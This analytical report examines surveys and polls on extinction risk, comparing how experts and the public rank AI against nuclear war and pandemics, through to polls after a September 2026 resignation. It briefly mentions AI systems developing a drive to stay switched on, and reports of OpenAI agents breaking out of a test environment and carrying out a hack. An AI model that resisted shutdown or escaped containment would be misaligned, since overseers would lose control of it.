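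The mean answer to the first version was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Both figures are accurate, but a few high answers can pull a mean far above the median. For example, if ten researchers answered 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%. Without the two highest answers, the mean would be 5.25%. A reporter who wrote that "the average AI researcher" sees a one-in-six chance of disaster would be describing almost none of the ten.

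Four of the ten (40%) give at least a 10% chance, which is also close to the real results. The share of researchers who put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. A writer can therefore describe the share as "half of AI researchers" or "a little over a third" by choosing the upper or lower figure.

As with the chief executives, those who didn't reply might have answered differently. If 40% of the respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others would have done so, to 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the sample of 2,778 is less reliable than its size suggests.

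The respondents' other forecasts also depended heavily on wording. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every *occupation*, they gave the same chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years. The respondents know a great deal about AI but, as Grace and colleagues point out, are not experts in forecasting.

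The survey provides some evidence about the effect of publicity, because AI Impacts had also asked the first two questions in 2022, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement. The medians were the same in both surveys, 5% and 10%, but the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. After a year of rapid progress and a great deal of alarming news, researchers had changed their minds much more about the speed of AI than about its danger. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues and a median at a round number can stay the same even if answers shift modestly.

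The survey doesn't show how researchers rank AI among extinction risks, because it had no comparable question about nuclear war or pandemics. A researcher who answers 5% for AI might put nuclear war at 1% or at 20%. The 5% also isn't directly comparable to the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear weapons. The two groups had different incentives and estimated different outcomes, and the researchers, unlike the superforecasters, didn't have months to think about their answers.

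### Which AI experts worry

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a smaller survey to study why AI experts disagree so much. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and said how well they knew terms from machine learning and AI safety.

The experts' views fell into two clusters. Some regarded AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. People in the first group knew less about AI safety research. Most of the experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. According to Field's summary, only 21% had heard of it, but the paper's detailed results imply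 at least 37%, since 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

Field suggested that a good way to start communicating about AI safety would be to explain the concepts better. This assumes that learning about the arguments makes people worry. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the arguments, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample came mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and they would be both familiar with the concepts and concerned whichever explanation is right.

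Among the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). This is a reasonable position for someone who, for example, puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks that people who put it at 50% are overstating it.

In a much larger survey from University College London, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction but worries more about disinformation would not be in the 3%, so the result can be consistent with the findings above, and the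 website's headline overstates it.

Respondents had no list to choose from and could give only one answer. Extinction was also being compared with other harms from AI, such as job losses or surveillance, rather than with nuclear war. Similarly, far more American voters considered extinction from AI likely than named AI as a top issue. The low figure is still informative because it shows that extinction isn't the first thing most AI researchers think of when asked what worries them, which AI Impacts' 16.2% alone doesn't reveal.

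### One scholar's ranking

Many writers take their order of extinction risks from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains a table of his personal estimates for the next 100 years. They include these:

| Threat | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
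| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which he defined as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so his figures should be higher than estimates of extinction. The difference is probably largest for AI.

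Ord and the superforecasters both ranked AI first, but by different margins. Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rated it five times as likely to cause extinction. Hadshar and the institute were therefore wrong about AI and nuclear war when they wrote that the two sources agreed on the ratios between the main threats, though not on their absolute size. Ord also put engineered pandemics second, 33 times above nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters put nuclear weapons second, seven times above engineered pathogens.

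Ord explicitly applied one definition and one period to every threat, so his ranking doesn't have the problem of the domain experts' columns. But it is only one person's judgement, and agreement between Ord and the tournament's experts is weaker evidence than it looks, since many of them belonged to the movement he helped to found.

### Do experts rank AI first?

People who have estimated the probabilities of several threats usually rate AI the most likely to cause extinction this century. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes, and the median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 5% from AI, about 2% from pathogens and 1% from nuclear war. The participants again had a special interest in the subject, but they answered fourteen years before ChatGPT, so recent headlines can't explain the order.

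The superforecasters are harder to dismiss as a self-selected group of worried people. Few had any connection with effective altruism, their estimates were low, and months of argument with more alarmed people barely changed those estimates. They still rated AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. General pessimism also affects the ranking much less than the probabilities, because participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens too.

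The argument against relying on these probabilities is that nobody has a track record on such questions. Good forecasters earn their reputation on events that happen often enough to count. If someone says "75%" a hundred times, anyone can check whether about 75 of the events occurred. Checking a forecaster's one-in-a-million estimates this way would take millions of them, but human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be alive to check the forecast afterward. Even for nuclear war, with almost 80 years of experience to draw on, participants couldn't agree on a base rate. Most took it to be zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far too small to count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definition. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team reported that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

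This objection weakens the probabilities more than the ranking, but it weakens the ranking too. Superforecasters' individual estimates for AI differed by many factors of ten, while their median for AI was only five times their median for nuclear weapons. An error much smaller than the disagreement within the group would be enough to reverse the order. Forecasters and specialists who compare extinction risks tend to put AI first, but their track record doesn't show that AI is the most likely cause of extinction.

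The tournament's next set of questions will be resolved in 2030, providing more evidence about the forecasters. One question is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Researchers will also be able to check whether people who can predict events eight years ahead have different views about extinction from those who can't.

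## A poll question on the causes of extinction, repeated since 2016

In September 2016 the polling company YouGov gave British adults a list of threats and asked them to choose up to three that were most likely to cause human extinction. It has repeated the question in Britain at least four times and has also put it to Americans. The question suits the subject better than the World Economic Forum's survey because it is about extinction rather than harm in general, and because the list has hardly changed (a zombie outbreak was on it in 2016 but not in 2022). However, respondents don't estimate probabilities, and the question doesn't specify a time period.

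| Threat | September 2016 | January 2022 | February 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | about 30% | 29% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 7% | 17% |

The pollsters have sometimes overstated these results. The first article about them, from YouGov, was titled *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause*. Respondents could choose up to three causes, so some of the 38% who chose nuclear war may have thought another cause was more likely.

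A threat's rank also depends on how the list divides up the dangers. In the January 2022 survey of 1,747 adults, YouGov (2022) also asked whether an extinction event was more likely to have a technological or an environmental cause. More people chose environmental causes, by 51% to 27%, yet nuclear war still ranked first on the list. The list has only two technological threats, nuclear war and AI, but at least five environmental ones: climate change, asteroids, earthquakes and volcanoes, solar flares, and the death of the bees. The percentages for those five add up to 113%, against 50% for the two technological threats. People who feared environmental causes spread their choices across several threats, while nearly everyone who feared technological causes chose nuclear war.

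### An invasion, a pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, a month after that survey. YouGov asked the question again before the end of February, and the share choosing nuclear war had risen by 18 points. YouGov found that the shares choosing other causes were effectively unchanged. Support for government contingency plans for a nuclear war rose by eight points, to 87%, with no such rise for any other threat.

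Nuclear war could gain so much without other threats losing support because many people had not used all their choices. In January, the 86% who named any cause made about 2.4 choices each (203 / 86). If YouGov had allowed only one choice, climate change or pandemics would probably have lost several points, making it look as if Britons had stopped worrying about them.

The invasion was evidence that nuclear war had become more likely, but not that such a war was more likely to kill everyone. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads had started a major war, and its president's threats raised the chance that someone would use one. The invasion also filled the news for weeks, so some of the 18 points may come from people who had always considered nuclear war a serious threat and now thought of it first. The poll can't distinguish them from people who changed their estimate.

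If news coverage alone had raised worry about nuclear war, that worry should fade as coverage declines. The share choosing nuclear war fell to 55% by 2023, still 12 points above its level before the invasion. *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Clive Field, 2025) records another British wave on January 20–21, 2025, with 2,225 respondents. The campaign group London CND reported in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* that about two thirds chose nuclear war in that wave. The worry had lasted almost three years, but the war and the news about it had continued too, so these polls can't show whether the worry would have faded with less coverage.

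Covid is the best evidence that news coverage alone doesn't change how people rank the causes of extinction. The pandemic dominated the news for two years, yet the share of Britons choosing a pandemic rose only from 27% in 2016 to 30% in January 2022, a change YouGov described as within the margin of error. The share choosing climate change rose 11 points over the same period. Support for pandemic contingency plans rose 11 points to 84%, so people hadn't ignored Covid. They may have concluded that a terrible disease can still leave almost everyone alive, and so come to see pandemics as a higher priority for action but not a likelier cause of extinction.

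No comparable disaster preceded AI's jump. YouGov (2023) reported that 17% of Britons chose AI, up ten percentage points from February 2022, and that no other threat had gained. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reported that AI had moved up to joint fifth place with the death of the bees.

YouGov published the result about a week after the extinction statement of May 30, 2023, and linked the two. It is doubtful how much the statement contributed to the ten-point change. YouGov put the gap between the waves at 15 months, which dates the new answers to around May, so many respondents may have answered before the statement came out. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT during those 15 months, and millions of people had seen for themselves what a chatbot could do. That was evidence about AI's abilities, though only indirectly about extinction. Earlier warnings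 that spring, and the repeated coverage of them, could also have contributed. With no wave in between, the poll can't separate the effects of these causes.

Headlines about AI may have had more effect than headlines about Covid because the most prominent warnings about AI were about human extinction. News about Covid was mostly about deaths, hospitals and lockdowns, and very little of it suggested that humanity might end.

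In the same survey, the share of Britons who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at 9–11%, which suggests that the jump in the share picking AI as a possible cause did not reflect a general rise in fear. Support for AI contingency plans rose from 43% in January 2022 to 64%, about the same as for asteroids. This was a much larger rise than in the share who picked AI from the list of causes.

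The headlines that followed seem to have added little. In spring 2023, 17% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival. In the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn, 18% did, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. About half thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs.

### Two American surveys six weeks apart

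YouGov asked 1,128 American adults the question on August 14–16, 2025, in a survey about AI, and asked 1,101 on September 25–27, in a survey about the Rapture, when some Christians believe the faithful will be taken up to heaven. A prediction that the Rapture would happen on September 23 had spread widely. The results are in YouGov's August release and *The Rapture* (2025).

| Threat | August 2025 | September 2025 |
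|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 34% | 35% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% |
| An extreme seismic event | 15% | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 14% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 7% |
| Don't know | 10% | 14% |

AI fell from fifth place to seventh. Chance could account for most of the fall, so the ranks alone are not good evidence that Americans had become noticeably calmer about AI.

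Working out the sampling error takes two steps. YouGov counts some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the sample less precise than its size suggests. If the weights average one and have a standard deviation of *s*, a sample of *n* people is about as precise as an unweighted one of *n* / (1 + *s*²). The standard deviations were 0.851 and 0.874, so the effective sample sizes were about 654 and 624. The 95% margin of error on the difference between 16% and 12% is then

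1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 654 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 624) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The fall was four points, just outside the margin. Even that is uncertain, because YouGov rounds its percentages, and the fall before rounding could have been anything from three points to five.

The figure for bees also fell four points between August and September, which makes the drop for AI look like even weaker evidence of a change in opinion. The drop for bees is statistically more convincing than AI's, because the margin of error is narrower for smaller percentages (about 3.1 points for bees). Yet there is no obvious reason why Americans would have become less worried about bees in that time. With a dozen entries on the list, one or two will often move this much by chance.

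The subject of the surveys is another possible explanation. In September, the extinction question came after ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which might have made people less likely to think of AI. But the share choosing a religious apocalypse, which those questions should have raised most, rose by only two points. In August, the extinction question came before all the questions about AI, so they shouldn't have inflated AI's share, provided that people answered the questions in the published order. Each survey also contained more than 60 other questions that YouGov didn't release with these results, and some of those could have affected the answers.

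We found no 2026 wave of the pick-list question, so we can't yet use it to tell how the headlines of September 2026 affected AI's ranking. YouGov has also repeated a question about concern that AI will end humanity. The share of liberals who are worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

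### Why the right chooses AI more often

On the pick-list, the political difference is reversed. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. With only a few hundred people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance, but other surveys show a gap in the same direction. In Britain in January 2022, 10% of Conservative voters and 6% of Labour voters chose AI. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of extinction, an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked it. In 2024, Elsey and Moss found that among British voters, those who backed Reform, a party to the right of the Conservatives, tended to be the most likely to name AI.

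Elsey and Moss suggested that this might have little to do with AI. Most people on the left use one of their choices on climate change (56% of Democrats in August 2025, against 12% of Republicans), which leaves them fewer for less obvious threats. A group can therefore rank AI higher than another group does without fearing it more. This explanation fits the single-choice question best, since anyone who picks climate change there can't pick AI. It is less convincing for YouGov's list, where many people don't use all three choices.

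### The same threats in other formats

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine possible causes of extinction one at a time, first how likely each was and then how concerned they were about it. People who said that a cause was impossible skipped the question about concern.

AI ranked fifth by concern, at 46%, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). It ranked only seventh by likelihood, at 44%, ahead of a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. An act of God ranked third by likelihood, at 62%, but below AI by concern, at 42%. Believers may expect God to end the world one day without being especially worried about it. More people also called an asteroid strike likely than AI, but fewer were concerned about one. The question had no time limit, and a large asteroid strike is likely over millions of years.

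Rethink Priorities ran its single-choice question in April 2023. An estimated 4% of Americans chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, placing it last of five named threats, while 42% chose nuclear war and 8% a pandemic. This is compatible with the other poll from that month, in which 44% called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely, because only the Rethink Priorities poll limited people to one choice.

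The table compares AI with nuclear war in each format. The last column divides nuclear war's share by AI's.

| Question | Where and when | AI | Nuclear war | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about each? (YouGov) | US, April 2023 | 46% | 66% | 1.4 |
| Is each likely? (YouGov) | US, April 2023 | 44% | 70% | 1.6 |
| Choose up to three (YouGov) | Britain, 2023 | 17% | 55% | 3.2 |
| Name three yourself (Elsey and Moss) | Britain, 2024 | 9% | 42% | 4.7 |
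| Choose one (Rethink Priorities) | US, April 2023 | 4% | 42% | 10.5 |

Nuclear war is ahead in every survey, which is a solid result given how much else differs between them. The size of its lead depends on the question format, and grows as the format makes people leave out more of the threats they take seriously. An organisation could therefore make the public seem more afraid of AI by asking about each threat separately, or less afraid by allowing a single choice. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, more than four times the share that had chosen AI from the list in 2023.

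The time limit in the question also affects the answers. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov's 44% came from a question with no time limit, so it would include people who expect the danger only thousands of years from now.

A pick-list can also give a higher figure than a question about likelihood. About a quarter of Americans say that climate change is very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, according to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world*, but 34–35% chose it from the list in 2025. Unless opinion shifted between the surveys, at least some of them must have thought it unlikely but more plausible than the other options. The pattern is reversed for AI. In the poll of US voters from mid-2026, 27% called extinction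 by AI likely, about the same share as for climate change, but only 12–16% of adults had chosen AI from the list the year before. The dates and samples differ, but the comparison suggests that fewer people choose AI from a list than its perceived likelihood alone would predict. Perhaps many people who agree that AI could end humanity don't think of it as one of the most important extinction risks.

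YouGov also tested whether earlier questions had inflated concern about AI. In a poll of 20,810 adults earlier in April 2023, it had asked about extinction after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected, so the second poll left that out, listed AI among eight other threats and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was 46% both times, which is good evidence against the objection that the pollsters had frightened people into expressing concern.

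YouGov also asked, before mentioning any particular cause, how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When asked about specific causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. At least 23% of respondents were therefore concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons but had not reported concern about extinction in general. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause, whether AI or another, evidently creates some of the concern that people then report. As with the odds-format test on the public, this probably distorts the percentages more than the ranking.

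The ranking differs between groups. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about extinction by AI, seven points fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons. Among those who never used them, 37% were concerned about AI, 32 points fewer than about nuclear weapons. Using AI may make its dangers easier to imagine, but frequent users are probably also younger, and 60% of adults under 30 worried about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65.

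### Without a list

Between July 31 and August 2, 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults, without suggesting any answers, to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They used a language model to sort the answers into categories, checked the categories by hand, and weighted the results to match the population. An estimated 9% named AI, 58% climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids.

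Which threat ranks first depends on how the answers are grouped. Many people wrote only "war" or something similar, which Elsey and Moss counted separately from nuclear weapons. Climate change ranked first under that grouping. With the two categories combined, 75% named war or weapons of mass destruction, compared with 65% who named climate change or other environmental problems.

In the 2024 study, 9% of people named AI, about half of the 17% who chose it from YouGov's list a year earlier. The real gap is probably larger, because about 90% of people in the 2024 study gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. Most threats therefore got higher shares when people came up with their own answers. Climate change, for example, rose from 38% to 58%. AI made up roughly 8% of all choices from YouGov's list but 3% of the answers in the 2024 study.

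Elsey and Moss offered two speculative explanations. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, a fear that goes away when a pollster's list shows that AI is an acceptable answer. The first would mean that AI has low salience, and the second that the free-recall figure understates how many people have AI in mind. An anonymous web form should reduce embarrassment, which slightly favours the first explanation.

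The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that wants more public awareness of existential risk from AI, has asked Americans a similar question since December 2022. Each survey had about 300 participants, recruited through the online panel Prolific. They listed, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The Observatory counted anyone who mentioned AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk, but not those who wrote only "technology".

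| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

The first survey took place just after the release of ChatGPT, and the latest took place before the headlines of September 2026. Each survey had 300 respondents, so the margin of error on the latest rise is about seven points, and a ten-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Chance could easily explain the three-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024.

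In its post, the Observatory calls the method a rough measurement and doesn't regard the 34% as very meaningful by itself. It reports that some participants don't take every question seriously and that some answers contradict themselves. It is more confident that awareness has risen since the start of 2026, and suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AI systems going rogue may be responsible. It also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is growing about as fast as it did after ChatGPT. The figures fit that, rising a little over one point a month in both periods, but each rate is based on only two small surveys.

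The Observatory's percentages are harder to believe than the rise in them. In Britain, a much larger share of people chose AI from a list than named it unprompted. In the United States, 24% named AI in the Observatory's free-recall question in December 2025, twice the 12% who chose it from YouGov's list that September. Removing a list can't plausibly make more people think of AI. Part of the difference comes from the Observatory's request for three answers, and opinion may have moved between the two polls. The main reason is probably the Observatory's choice of participants. People who do paid online tasks spend more time with computers than most Americans, and they may have come across AI in many other studies. Such a sample could have noticed the risk earlier than the rest of the country, so its 34% is a poor estimate of how many Americans would name AI today, even if the rise from 7% is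 real.

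## September 2026: a resignation, a week of headlines and the polls that followed

On Tuesday, September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that he had not called it fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

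The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he estimated the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Unlike most p(doom) figures, his has both a date and a clear outcome. On a ten-year scale, it lies between Geoffrey Hinton's estimate and Alex Turner's. Hubinger added that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly heading towards such a plan.

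### The week's headlines

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, recounts what followed. On September 9 the *Guardian* published an analysis that quoted worried experts and sceptics. One sceptic, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues. On September 12, Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that a few had considered property in the countryside. He put the worst case at two years but also described a scenario that would take six months to a year, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

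Other writers focused on the public's reaction to the warnings. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column published on September 10, described AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. Two days later Vox ran the headline "The week the AI freakout went mainstream", and Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries boiling over in offices and around dinner tables. Politico's pollsters did not start asking Americans about the risk until September 13, so some of the press had announced a change in public opinion before the main polls could measure one.

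Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, so the plan for the bill predated the headlines. They unveiled it on September 23. On September 11, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether he had concerns about extinction. He said he had none and that he worried about not winning at AI. Within days he was calling the idea of extinction from AI a hoax. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which covered the new Politico poll, reported on September 16 that Senator Chris Van Hollen had called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime.

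In *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, Josh of Arc (2026) thought that public opinion was moving, but quoted a reply from the writer Claire Berlinski, who saw "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress.

### How much attention the story got

The best available count covers Coxon's post, not the news coverage. In the September 9 newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Hopkins (2026) reports that the post had 104 million views, but the copy of the post embedded there shows 70 million, along with 463,000 likes and 87,500 reposts. The view count was probably still rising while Hopkins wrote.

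Either figure is very large for a resignation notice, but a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several views. On the lower count, the post got about one like for every 150 views. Web searches would be a more informative measure, because searching takes some effort. Searches for "AI extinction" were still rare in late 2025, so a large rise in September 2026 would have been easy to see.

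Coxon's resignation was only one source of the attention. On the Tuesday he resigned, according to Josh of Arc, news was already spreading that an unreleased OpenAI model had coordinated 10,000 agents for 88 hours to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the mathematics of fluids. The model had found something new but had not solved the full problem. People were also reading about OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment and carried out a hack. *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026) reported on September 16 that another Google DeepMind safety researcher, Bilal Chughtai, had quit with a warning that AI could kill everyone. A poll taken late in the month would measure the combined effect of these stories.

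### Six polls, six questions

Measuring whether the headlines changed public opinion requires a poll taken before them. SmarterArticles cites a Yahoo News survey by YouGov from October 2025, in which 53% of US adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Jain reported 27% for a similar question in the poll of voters from May and June 2026.

The most quoted figure from after the resignation comes from an online poll that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the poll in some detail. Three more polls followed that month: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), an Economist/YouGov poll covered in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*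 (2026).

| Poll | Who answered | Field dates | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 1,770 US adults | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument (Jain) | 3,008 registered US voters | May 29–June 3, 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 US adults | September 13–15, 2026 | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
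| CBS News | Americans | Released September 18, 2026 | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Economist/YouGov | Americans | September 18–21, 2026 | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | US adults | Released September 30, 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

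The two earlier polls differ by 26 points, although both came before the September headlines. One surveyed voters and the other adults, and "destroy humanity", unlike "go extinct", can include a collapse with survivors. Opinion may also have moved in the months between them. But the share of Americans expecting the end of humanity seems unlikely to have halved while the share naming AI unprompted in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys was rising. The wording or the answer options probably explain much of the gap.

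The two baselines are so far apart that the size of any change depends heavily on which one a writer uses. Politico's three answers add up to 63%, ten points above Yahoo's 53% and 36 above The Argument's 27%. SmarterArticles compared the 63% with Yahoo's 53% and concluded that "the belief rose on cue", but a person who sees a "moderate risk" of something need not think it likely. If only the 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain count as thinking it likely, belief fell by 16 points from Yahoo's poll.

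Hubinger's own estimate shows how little the two questions have in common. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at a little over 10%, and no higher in the long run, would have to answer Yahoo's question with some version of "not likely", but could easily tell Politico's pollsters that the risk was moderate or significant. That person would count as unworried in Yahoo's October poll and worried in Politico's September poll without having changed their mind.

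News outlets overstated the Politico result. The Express Tribune rounded 63% up to "about two-thirds", and Common Dreams wrote in its headline that 63% "fear" AI could end humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstated it most. Pollsters asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it. The 63% is a majority only because it includes people who called the risk moderate. The word "now" in Landymore's title also implies that most Americans had recently changed their minds, which a single poll can't show.

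Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest figure of the month, but its question is also the easiest to say yes to. It measures concern rather than likelihood, includes the words "could potentially", and refers to a threat to survival, which need not end in extinction. Before the headlines, YouGov had found only 41% of Americans concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The 32-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much concern rose, because the questions differ. YouGov's question covered any technology, including AI, so anyone concerned that AI will end humanity should also have said they were concerned. In practice, people report more concern when a pollster names a specific cause, as YouGov found in 2023.

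On September 10, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 1% could call that realistic, so the answers are not comparable with those from YouGov's British poll that had people pick from a list. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed the week's warnings, but "impact" covers jobs and schools as well as survival.

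None of the six American questions compares AI with another threat, so the answers can show that Americans are worried about AI, but not that AI has overtaken nuclear war or pandemics. AI's rank could even have fallen while worry about it rose, if the war with Iran raised fears of nuclear war even more.

### Where a pollster repeated the question

The cleanest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. Its March release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had reported that a growing number of people saw more harm than good. Opinion had therefore soured by March and barely changed over the next six months, which ended with a week of alarming AI headlines.

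This is good evidence that the headlines did not turn Americans against AI in general, but weaker evidence about whether they changed fears of extinction. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone within ten years could reasonably keep the same answer about daily life while becoming much more afraid of the long run, because the warning has no bearing on whether a chatbot is useful at work this week.

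The other repeated question is about extinction. According to YouGov, the share of American liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, while the share among conservatives barely changed. If liberals make up about three in ten adults, that rise alone would add nearly six points to the national figure (0.3 × 19).

The comparison spans three years, so it cannot isolate the effect of one week. Liberals may have become more worried at any point since 2023, for instance when Trump returned to office and embraced the AI industry. Conservatives lived through the same three years of warnings, but their level of worry did not change overall. This is evidence against the idea that alarming news frightens everyone who sees it. If the coverage had an effect, it depended on the audience's politics or on which coverage they saw.

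The size of the political gap also depends on which answers are counted. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The published figures from the Economist/YouGov poll cover only the strongest answer, and the share of Democrats who chose it was 24 points higher than the share of Republicans. That question covered the risks of AI as a whole, so some of the Democrats were presumably thinking of jobs or misinformation.

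Trump posted his "hoax" remarks on September 14, halfway through Politico's fieldwork. Some of his voters answered before then and others may not have seen the remarks, so the 60% does not show that they had heard his view and rejected it. He had already said, though, that he had no concerns about extinction.

### Pause, slow down or stop

Pollsters also asked in September what people wanted done about AI, and the answers again depended on the options offered. Politico's pollsters offered two main positions: 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News summarized its poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

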